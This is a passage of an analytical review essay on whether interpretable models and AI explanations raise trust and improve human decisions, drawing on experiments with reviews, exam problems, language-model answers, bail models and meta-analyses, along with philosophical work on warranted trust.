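Questionnaires can miss a change in trust or show one that isn't there. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated their trust in an optimization program at baseline and again with explanations. Among those given explanations in the form of rules, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9, or about 0.4 standard deviations. But they rated the program's understandability and predictability at 3.2 out of 5 both times, while their general tendency to trust automation rose from 2.7 to 2.9. There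 is no obvious reason for an explanation of one program to change that general tendency, so some of the increase may come from growing used to the program or from answering the same questions twice.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* measured reliance instead of using rating scales, partly because people can misread the items on those scales. Reliance has its own problems as a measure, but it can detect some effects, since both stated accuracy and outcome feedback clearly changed it.

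An experiment could test whether transparency appears to leave trust unchanged only because the trust measure is too insensitive or the display fails to teach people how the model works. Along with transparency, it could vary something known to affect trust, such as telling some people that the model is 60% accurate and others that it is 90% accurate. It would also test how well everyone understands the model's workings. If stated accuracy changes trust but showing the workings doesn't, even though people have learned them, then neither the measure nor the display is a likely reason.

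### Which explanations are compatible

Judging by results and trusting by default are compatible explanations. People may give a model some trust at the start because it seems intelligent, then adjust that trust as they see how it performs. Transparency would have little influence at either stage. The two explanations still have different implications for people who have seen no results. Transparency should affect their trust if people usually disregard it in favor of results, but not if they already trust the model by default.

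Lack of effort and cancellation can't both apply to the same person at the same moment, because someone who ignores an explanation can't find reasons for doubt in it. But they can apply to different people, or to one person at different times. Kizilcec combines them this way in his theory that people pay little attention to an explanation until the outcome disappoints them.

When people already trust a model highly, gains and losses in trust are unlikely to balance out. Trust near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise, so an explanation that reassures some people and worries others should lower the average.

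Transparency may also affect trust in ways the experiments failed to detect, in which case there is no lack of effect to explain. If an experiment taught people too little about the model, a finding of unchanged trust is not evidence that they judged the model by its results or already trusted it. This problem is more serious for the dating and bike-rental experiments than for the apartment experiments, which tested people's understanding.

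For the first two apartment experiments, the most plausible of these explanations is that people judged the model by its results. Everyone saw how the model performed on ten apartments, people learned the simple formula, and those with a clear model showed no sign of extra doubt when it made its largest mistake. But no experiment has compared the explanations directly, and doing so would take many participants. For example, researchers could test whether transparency has a larger effect on people who haven't seen a model's results than on people who have. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects, they would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. Ahn and colleagues had half that total, divided among six groups.

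## Whether more trust leads to better decisions

Whether relying more on a model improves people's decisions depends on which of its answers they rely on more. The last premise of the argument for interpretability is that more use leads to better decisions, but people can also use a model's wrong answers. In the first two apartment experiments, for example, clear models increased reliance on an inflated price.

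### Accepting right and wrong advice

Researchers sort a person's decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Ratings of trust don't show how often each of these happens. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

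Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. An explanation then raises both figures by 10 percentage points. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers the person accepts. The table shows the person's accuracy with three different AIs.

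| AI's accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 52% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 66% | 72% | 80% |

The explanation has not helped the person tell right answers from wrong ones, since r is 20 points higher than w in both cases. Accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × 10 points, so the change depends only on how accurate the AI is. With the best of the three AIs, the person gains 6 points, but would have gained 14 by accepting every answer without reading anything.

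A person does better than the AI alone only if the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they reject. With the explanation and the AI that is 80% accurate, the person corrects 8 mistakes in every 100 cases but rejects 16 right answers.

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use stricter measures, which require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice so that answers they would have chosen anyway can be left out. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

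### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions.

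Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks, with about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of these reviews correctly, while people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews in preliminary tests. The third task used logic questions from the US law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

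Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for law questions it was a short argument written by the researchers. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding the explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = .24). The results for the other two tasks were similar.

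The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness," which describes the results on these two tasks but not on the third. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people found most of its mistakes on book reviews obvious and may then have learned to rely on it less.

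The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which added an argument for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only when it is wrong, and even then, a person who rejects its answer to a law question with four options may choose another wrong one.

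The comparison group saw a confidence score, which already gave them some idea of when to doubt the AI. These results therefore don't show whether explanations help people who have no other information.

### Reasons and sources from a language model

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when users don't ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect how much people rely on the answers. They called the reasons explanations, although the reasons are arguments for an answer and may not describe how the model reached it.

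Their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response attributed to an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each response included a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Everyone saw each of these four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

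| Response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Overall accuracy here averages a person's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a preliminary test got right, so the AI's wrong answer was often the one people would have given anyway. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the agreement rates can't distinguish relying on the AI from already agreeing with it.

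Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Each increase has a margin of error of about 5 points. This result is close to the imagined case in which acceptance rises equally for right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 48.5% to 49.6%.

Participants apparently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI's justification at 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An explanation also raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 when the AI was wrong.

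Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points on average and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8, which improved overall accuracy by about 6 points. These two effects differed significantly (p = .002 for responses without an explanation). Participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the responses that had any.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong, so people who checked them could find the mistake. People could not do this with broken or invented sources, like some of those in Li and Aral's experiment.

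Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. But the researchers had not randomly assigned the contradictions, and with only three such questions, something else about them might explain the difference.

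### Reasoning traces and exam problems

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested whether traces and other explanations help people judge answers they can't check themselves.

The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of them correct, and judged whether each one was right. Participants received $3, plus $0.25 for every correct judgment.

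The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- *Answer only*: the problem and the AI's answer.
- *Reasoning trace*: the answer and everything the model had written before it.
- *Summary*: the answer and a shorter version of the trace, written by another model.
- *One-sided explanation*: the answer and an argument that it was right, which another model wrote afterwards.
- *Two-sided explanation*: the answer and arguments both for and against it.

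Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell the difference. Their figures only partly support these conclusions.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | "False trust" |
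|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation did.

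The paper also reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. These come from a slightly different count, in which traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 76.0%. They provide a second way to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. Since half of the AI's answers were right,

acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

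By this calculation, the answer-only group accepted 53.4% of wrong answers (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533), and the group shown reasoning traces accepted 55.3% (0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579). Traces therefore raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2.

The conclusion that acceptance rises whether or not the answer is right fits one-sided explanations slightly better. They raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 4 or 5, depending on the figures used.

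These differences are all imprecise because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments. The difference between traces and no explanation in how often people accepted wrong answers has a margin of error of roughly ±14 points, so traces may have misled people more than the averages show. The regressions compare each group only with the two-sided group, so they don't test whether traces or one-sided explanations were worse than no explanation.

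**The definition of false trust.** Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = accepted wrong answers / all accepted answers

They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But by their definition, false trust was higher in the answer-only group (47.3%) than in any of the four groups that saw an explanation.

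In a footnote, they suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. This is plausible, since someone who accepted answers at random would have a false-trust rate of 50%. But if people did better with explanations because they otherwise knew too little, the explanations must have been somewhat informative.

The preference for two-sided explanations over one-sided ones has more support. In the regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = .017). Even this result is uncertain, because a separate confidence interval for the size of the difference includes zero.

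People said that one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases. This was the highest rate for any kind of explanation, even though another model had written the one-sided explanations after the answer was already fixed. The rate was lowest for reasoning traces, at 56.5%.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Helpful-looking traces may have misled people, but people rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may instead have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

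Palod and colleagues used an AI that was right half the time, because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are rarely wrong, whatever explanation they see. This accuracy works well for testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but not for estimating how much an explanation would help with a better model. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 59% with the answer alone. But they would probably accept more answers once they noticed how accurate the AI was.

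In other experiments, reported in *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that persuasive explanations can keep trust in wrong answers nearly as high as trust in right ones.

Methods that make people think harder about the advice may work better than explaining it. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or similar examples among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The methods they list as improving it include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which pushes people to think about a problem before they accept an answer. In the dropout experiment, however, asking people to decide first had the opposite effect.

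### A misleading explanation of a biased model

In the experiments with language models, people misplaced their trust when they accepted a wrong answer. Trust can also be misplaced in a model that is usually right but reaches its answers in an unacceptable way. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested whether an explanation could hide such a problem.

Researchers built a model, written as readable if-then rules, that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It was right 83% of the time on cases not used to build it. Some of its rules used race and gender, the two facts that 47 law students in a survey most wanted such a model to leave out. The model used neither of the facts the students most wanted it to include, which were whether a defendant had been in jail before and whether they had missed a court date.

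The researchers then wrote three explanations, each a different set of if-then rules that imitated the model. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Used race and gender | Used jail record and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
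|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be easily explained by chance. If the figures are 1 student out of 11 for the actual rules and 7 out of 10 for the second explanation, p is about .008. The reasons the students gave also mostly concerned race and gender.

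The misleading explanations were accurate by the usual standard, fidelity, which is the share of cases in which an explanation and the model give the same prediction. All three explanations scored between 97% and 99%. An explanation can have high fidelity and still use different facts from the model, because other facts about a person can reveal their race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. A model predicts 1 whenever x₂ is at least 0, but the explanation given is that it predicts 1 whenever x₁ is at least 0. The explanation matches the model's prediction in every case, so its fidelity is 100%, even if x₂ is race and the model never uses x₁.

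This experiment shows that information about how a model works can greatly change trust when the information concerns something people feel strongly about. Nothing in the apartment model was likely to offend anyone as much as the use of race in a bail decision. But trust was highest when the explanation was misleading, and people who saw the actual rules had good reason to reject the model. No group saw the model without rules or an explanation, so the results don't show whether the actual rules lowered trust, the misleading explanation raised it, or both.

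A more flexible explanation may make such problems harder to hide. The researchers let another six students explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as one of how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model.

### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of whether explanations make people more accurate. In every study, people chose from a set of answers, and a separate group received each kind of help.

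People who had an AI's predictions with explanations were more accurate than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations on average [0.28, 0.76]. But they were only 0.09 standard deviations [0.01, 0.16] more accurate than people who had the predictions alone, in a comparison that included 7,706 participants. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions themselves.

Accuracy among people who saw explanations of beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point. The average effect is significantly different from zero, but its whole confidence interval is below 0.2, the conventional size of a small effect.

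The true average may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting, and found that studies with a higher risk reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Average benefit of explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The figure for low-risk studies is not significantly different from zero (p = .38). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 [−0.01, 0.15].

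*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had already found almost the same average with far less data. It estimated the benefit of explanations over AI predictions alone at 0.07 standard deviations [−0.15, 0.30]. It also calculated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations might help considerably in one setting and do harm in another.

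Haag found less disagreement among the larger set of studies. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement, and the average without them was 0.10. The type of explanation didn't account for the remaining differences. The average benefit was 0.11 for explanations that showed the importance of each feature, 0.07 for those that showed similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, but these differences were not significant (p = .49).

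A small average benefit can arise because explanations hardly change which advice people accept, or because they raise acceptance of right and wrong advice together, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to pool acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

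## Testing the argument that interpretability earns trust

The argument is that seeing how a model works helps people understand it, understanding it leads them to trust it, trusting it leads them to use it, and using it leads them to make better decisions. Defenders can revise each step to fit the experiments, but some of the revisions undermine one another.

### Seeing how a model works and understanding it

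The experiments support this step for very small models. People who saw the clear two-feature apartment model predicted its output much better than people with a black box, but people who saw all eight weights of the larger model predicted worst.

A defender can answer that a model nobody can follow isn't interpretable, however much of it is visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly argue that users' behavior, not the modeler's intuition, should decide what counts as interpretable. But this makes it true by definition that people can understand an interpretable model. A developer can then call a new model interpretable only after testing whether people understand it, and it is unclear how many useful models would pass.

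Explanations added to a complex model afterwards are also hard to check, as Robbins (2025) describes in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* People use machine learning to find patterns that they can't put into words, so judging an explanation in words is like judging a translation from a language that nobody can read. Developers can do some checks, such as altering one feature at a time to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies, but ordinary users rarely can. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations matched nearly all of the bail model's predictions, so even a careful reader could have misunderstood the model.

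### Understanding a model and trusting it

In the apartment experiments, people who understood the model better did not follow it more closely, and only one of two experiments found that they had more confidence in it. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) collects statements from many researchers who expect explanations to produce trust. It concludes that nobody should assume this in general, because trust may already be at its maximum, an explanation may reveal a fault, and some people can't use an explanation to evaluate the system.

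*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise version of the claim. It calls trust that comes from a model's reasoning "intrinsic trust" and sets two conditions for it. The person must understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must agree with the person's existing beliefs about good reasoning on the task. A doctor who cites respectable studies earns this kind of trust. A layperson with no such beliefs about a specialist task can't have intrinsic trust in a model that does it, even if the model is a decision tree that is easy to read.

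This could explain why understanding the apartment model had so little effect. Participants learned that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, but few of them probably knew whether that was reasonable in Manhattan. The law students who saw rules for a bail model had firm views about race and gender, and their trust depended heavily on whether the rules mentioned either one. However, the second apartment experiment used prices close to the national median, which should have made the weights easier to judge. People still relied on the clear model no more than on the black box.

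The more precise version also gives up part of the original claim, since people will distrust a model whose reasoning conflicts with their beliefs. Rudin and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself" and could also lead to distrust. Atf and Lewis describe Dwyer's similar distinction between trust enforcement, which uses selected information to make people trust a system, and trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. A company that wants customers to trust its product regardless of its quality has no reason to prefer trust empowerment.

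Some philosophers deny that trust in AI requires understanding. *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that bettors trust chess experts whose thinking only other experts could follow. Baron argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that some kinds of trust require explainability, but that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. Philosophers often distinguish such richer trust from mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), explains that patients expect goodwill as well as competence from a physician and may feel betrayed if they don't get it, whereas nobody should feel betrayed by a light bulb.

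Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have sound inductive grounds, which would presumably include a long record of success. Fan objects that the systems' opacity disqualifies them as objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron.

Even if Baron is right, understanding a model could increase trust without being necessary for it. Also, a good record is a reliable guide only if future cases resemble past ones. In Lipton's pneumonia example, hospitals had given patients with asthma extra care, which made the past cases misleading. A developer could discover this problem by reading the model, but not by checking its accuracy on those cases.

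### Warranted trust and trustworthiness

More trust is desirable only if the model deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define trust in relation to a contract, something specific the model is supposed to do, such as predict accurately or not discriminate by race. A person trusts a model to fulfill a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact fulfill the contract, so a model may be trustworthy for accuracy but not for fairness.

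Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if it comes from the model's trustworthiness. If people trust a good model because it has a polished interface, their trust is unwarranted, because they would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

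To test whether people's trust in a model is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring that trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. The more it changes, the more warranted it was. Yin and colleagues did something similar when they varied a model's score and found that people followed the model more after a better score. An equivalent test of interpretability would show whether people's trust depends more on a model's quality when they can see how the model works.

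We can't answer that question by measuring average trust. Suppose a bank's risk officer reviews ten loan models, three of which have a serious hidden fault. All ten did equally well in tests, so she rates her trust in each at 7 out of 10. After reading the models, she raises her rating of the seven sound ones to 8 and lowers her rating of the three faulty ones to 2, so her average rating falls to 6.2.

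average trust after reading = (7 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 6.2

The officer now rates the sound models 6 points above the faulty ones, where before she saw no difference, and the bank can reject the three faulty ones. An experiment that compared only averages would find that interpretability had reduced trust. The inspection succeeded because it lowered her trust in the faulty models, which Jacovi and colleagues call warranted distrust.

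Warranted trust can still be excessive. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, give the example of a physician who stops checking a medical AI because a new feature displays summary statistics of its training data. They therefore hold that trust should also be justified, meaning that the person has good reasons to believe the system is trustworthy.

Kästner and colleagues include justification in their definition of trustworthiness itself. For them, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if

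1. it works properly in that context, and
2. the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

By this definition, a cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about its components. An accurate explanation could make the system trustworthy to the oncologist even if the oncologist's trust in it didn't change. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical point about what people would be justified in believing, so experiments on trust can't refute it. But good test results could justify the same belief, so an explanation is only one way to make a system trustworthy in this sense.

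They advise designers to aim for trustworthiness before trust, for three reasons. Designers have more control over trustworthiness, because trust also depends on marketing, preconceptions and what other people think. An untrustworthy system that people trust can do great harm, as when a judge relies on a racist risk assessment. People are likely to lose trust in a bad system once it fails, but their trust in a good one can grow over time.

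The weakness of this advice is that a good system may not help anyone if nobody trusts it enough to use it. In the bike-rental experiment, almost nobody who refused to use the model predicted more accurately than it did. Kästner and colleagues agree that a system should ideally be both trustworthy and trusted.

### Trusting a model and using it

Reported trust correlated only weakly with reliance in the student-dropout experiment, and Dietvorst and colleagues made people more willing to use a model without notably changing their confidence in it. Trust may lead people to use a model, but other factors clearly do too.

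A defender of the argument can reply that these studies did not measure trust properly. Jacovi and colleagues, like Lee and See, hold that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of the seven sets of language tasks they reviewed, all commonly used to study interpretability, were both laborious and serious enough for questions of trust to be meaningful.

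Ferrario and Loi tie trust to behavior. On their account, people trust something fully when they believe it to be trustworthy and therefore rely on it with little or no monitoring. They describe four kinds of physician to show that belief and monitoring can come apart:

| | Checks the AI little | Checks the AI closely |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds for believing it trustworthy | Trained physician who has learned its error patterns | Careful physician who looks for obvious errors |
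| No good grounds | Enthusiast impressed by its interface | Skeptic who is new to the job and has never used it |

The careful physician might report high trust in the AI on a questionnaire and still overrule it often. A group with many such people could easily show a weak correlation between reported trust and reliance.

If trust means relying on a model without monitoring it, then people who trust a model use it by definition. But this definition makes it harder to see how explanations could increase trust, because reading an explanation of each output is a form of monitoring. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that the two goals conflict because explanations are useful only if decision-makers examine them critically, whereas trusting a system means no longer asking whether it is reliable. The paper suggests that some people may need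 to examine the explanations while others trust the system.

Ferrario and Loi argue that if a physician checks an AI's explanations for a month, finds nothing wrong and then checks less, the physician's later trust would have to rest on the AI's reliability, which tests can establish without explanations. This is less convincing for faults that the tests don't cover. For instance, a month of explanations might show that the AI never relies on which hospital took an image, which its accuracy in one hospital would not reveal. Ferrario and Loi also discuss what would justify checking less, and leave open whether explanations actually lead physicians to do so.

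### Using a model and making better decisions

Using a model more doesn't always lead to better decisions, since people may accept more of both its wrong and right answers, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The simplest defense is to limit the claim to models more accurate than their users. But testing a model on past cases can show whether it is more accurate than its users, without anyone understanding how it works. If it is much more accurate, users might do best to accept all its predictions, and then they would have no use for explanations.

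Ferrario and Loi propose a more interesting defense, in which people are supposed to trust an AI and its user together, a combination they call the AI-user dyad. A patient, for instance, depends on a physician who uses an AI, not on the AI alone. An explanation could make the dyad more reliable. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether an image shows skin cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate on average than physicians with the same experience. An explanation then shows that the AI relied mainly on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist disregards its answer. The explanation lowers the dermatologist's trust in the AI but gives the patient more reason to trust the diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi argue that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

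This defense depends on whether explanations help users catch mistakes. In the studies that Haag pooled, explanations improved accuracy very little on average. The dermatologist also had advantages that many participants lacked, including the training to recognize an irrelevant explanation and a prior reason to doubt the AI's answer. Ferrario and Loi suggest that, since hospitals are unlikely to publish each physician's error rate, explainability could serve as a sign that a physician and an AI work reliably together, but the small average benefit would make it a weak sign.

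In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that accuracy is a poor guide to outcomes because people have to oversee an AI and answer for its decisions. Problems with oversight or accountability can make outcomes worse even when the AI is more accurate than what it replaced. Buijsman recommends avoiding systems in which people only check outputs. But people could use an opaque AI in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the decision, which is a weaker requirement than explaining the model.

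### Trusting a model on an expert's word

The apartment experiments tested laypeople, who may have been the wrong people to test. Experts are more likely to meet the conditions for intrinsic trust because they know what good reasoning in their field looks like.

However, expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues that concluded that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust. Robbins cites another in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning found SHAP explanations confusing and performed no better with them.

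Experts could also help people who never look at the model themselves. An auditor or developer could inspect it, and everyone else could trust it on the expert's word, which Jacovi and colleagues call gaining trust "by proxy." For that trust to be warranted:

- the auditor must have access to the real model and be able to recognize its faults;
- the auditor must report those faults honestly, even if the developer is paying for the audit;
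- users must learn of the verdict and be able to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones;
- users must trust the model less if the verdict is bad;
- the verdict must apply to the version of the model in use and to its current purpose.

Suppose that 20% of models have a hidden fault. Auditors who can read the models approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Auditors who can only test the outputs also approve 90% of the sound ones, but they miss more faults and approve 70% of the faulty ones. The share of approved models that are sound is then

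with reading: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 95%

without reading: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 84%

Users would have good reason to trust a model more if the auditor who approved it could understand how it works, even if they never saw its workings themselves. The apartment experiments compared users who saw the model's weights with users who didn't, so they could not have detected this benefit and their results are not evidence against it.

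Ferrario and Loi consider a patient who trusts an AI because its developers used explanations to test it. They argue that the patient should care only about how reliable the AI turned out to be, and that it would be a mistake to trust an explainable model with few tests more than a black box that had succeeded in a larger and more varied set of cases. This is persuasive if the patient is trusting the AI to be accurate, but less so if the patient is trusting it not to use race, because models that use different facts about people can give the same answer in almost every case.

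Philosophers also disagree about whether experts can vouch for an opaque system. Koskinen denies both that developers can be responsible for how such a system processes information and that explanations can give the public reasons that justify its outputs. In response, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks both are possible and notes that scientific conclusions are always somewhat uncertain, even without AI. Trust through experts requires models that experts can understand if Koskinen is right, but transparency is less important if Peters is right, because experts can then sometimes vouch for black boxes too.

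von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, would shift attention from the AI to the people and institutions around it, and make those worthy of trust. Some evidence suggests that people do judge a system partly by who stands behind it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations had little influence on them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had made it and not a company seeking profit.

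*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that certify AI systems. One interviewee said that approval by professionals creates trust, while others valued being able to look at the criteria themselves. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines certificates and mathematical proofs as reasons to trust automated investment advice. It argues that they are worth studying because explanations leave users with the burden of judging correctly.

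These studies are about how people respond to a system's makers or to an endorsement. A test of the whole process would also have to check whether reading a model leads to better endorsements. Researchers could build sound and faulty models, let some auditors read them and others only test their outputs, and give users the verdicts. If the indirect route works, users whose auditors had read the models should rely more on the sound ones and less on the faulty ones than other users do.

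### Reasons for interpretability other than trust

Developers who can read a model may be able to correct it before anyone uses it, and users then benefit whether or not they know about the correction. *Attitudinal Tensions* adds that explanations can help investigators trace the cause of a malfunction, even if users had stopped reading them. Simple models may also be less vulnerable to mistakes in their data. Rudin and colleagues criticize COMPAS, a system US courts have used to predict reoffending, because it could require more than 130 variables and a typing error in one of them can affect the result. They also see no scientific evidence that interpretable models are less accurate in general, so developers may often get these benefits without losing accuracy.

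A regulator may want to know whether a bail model uses race, whether or not the answer makes anyone trust the model. Robbins argues that explainable AI can't help with ethical problems, because it adds "an opaque process on top of an opaque process." But Robbins considers only explanations added afterwards, so a regulator could avoid the objection by requiring a model with readable rules. Even if those rules don't mention race, the model could still use it indirectly, because other facts about a person can reveal it.

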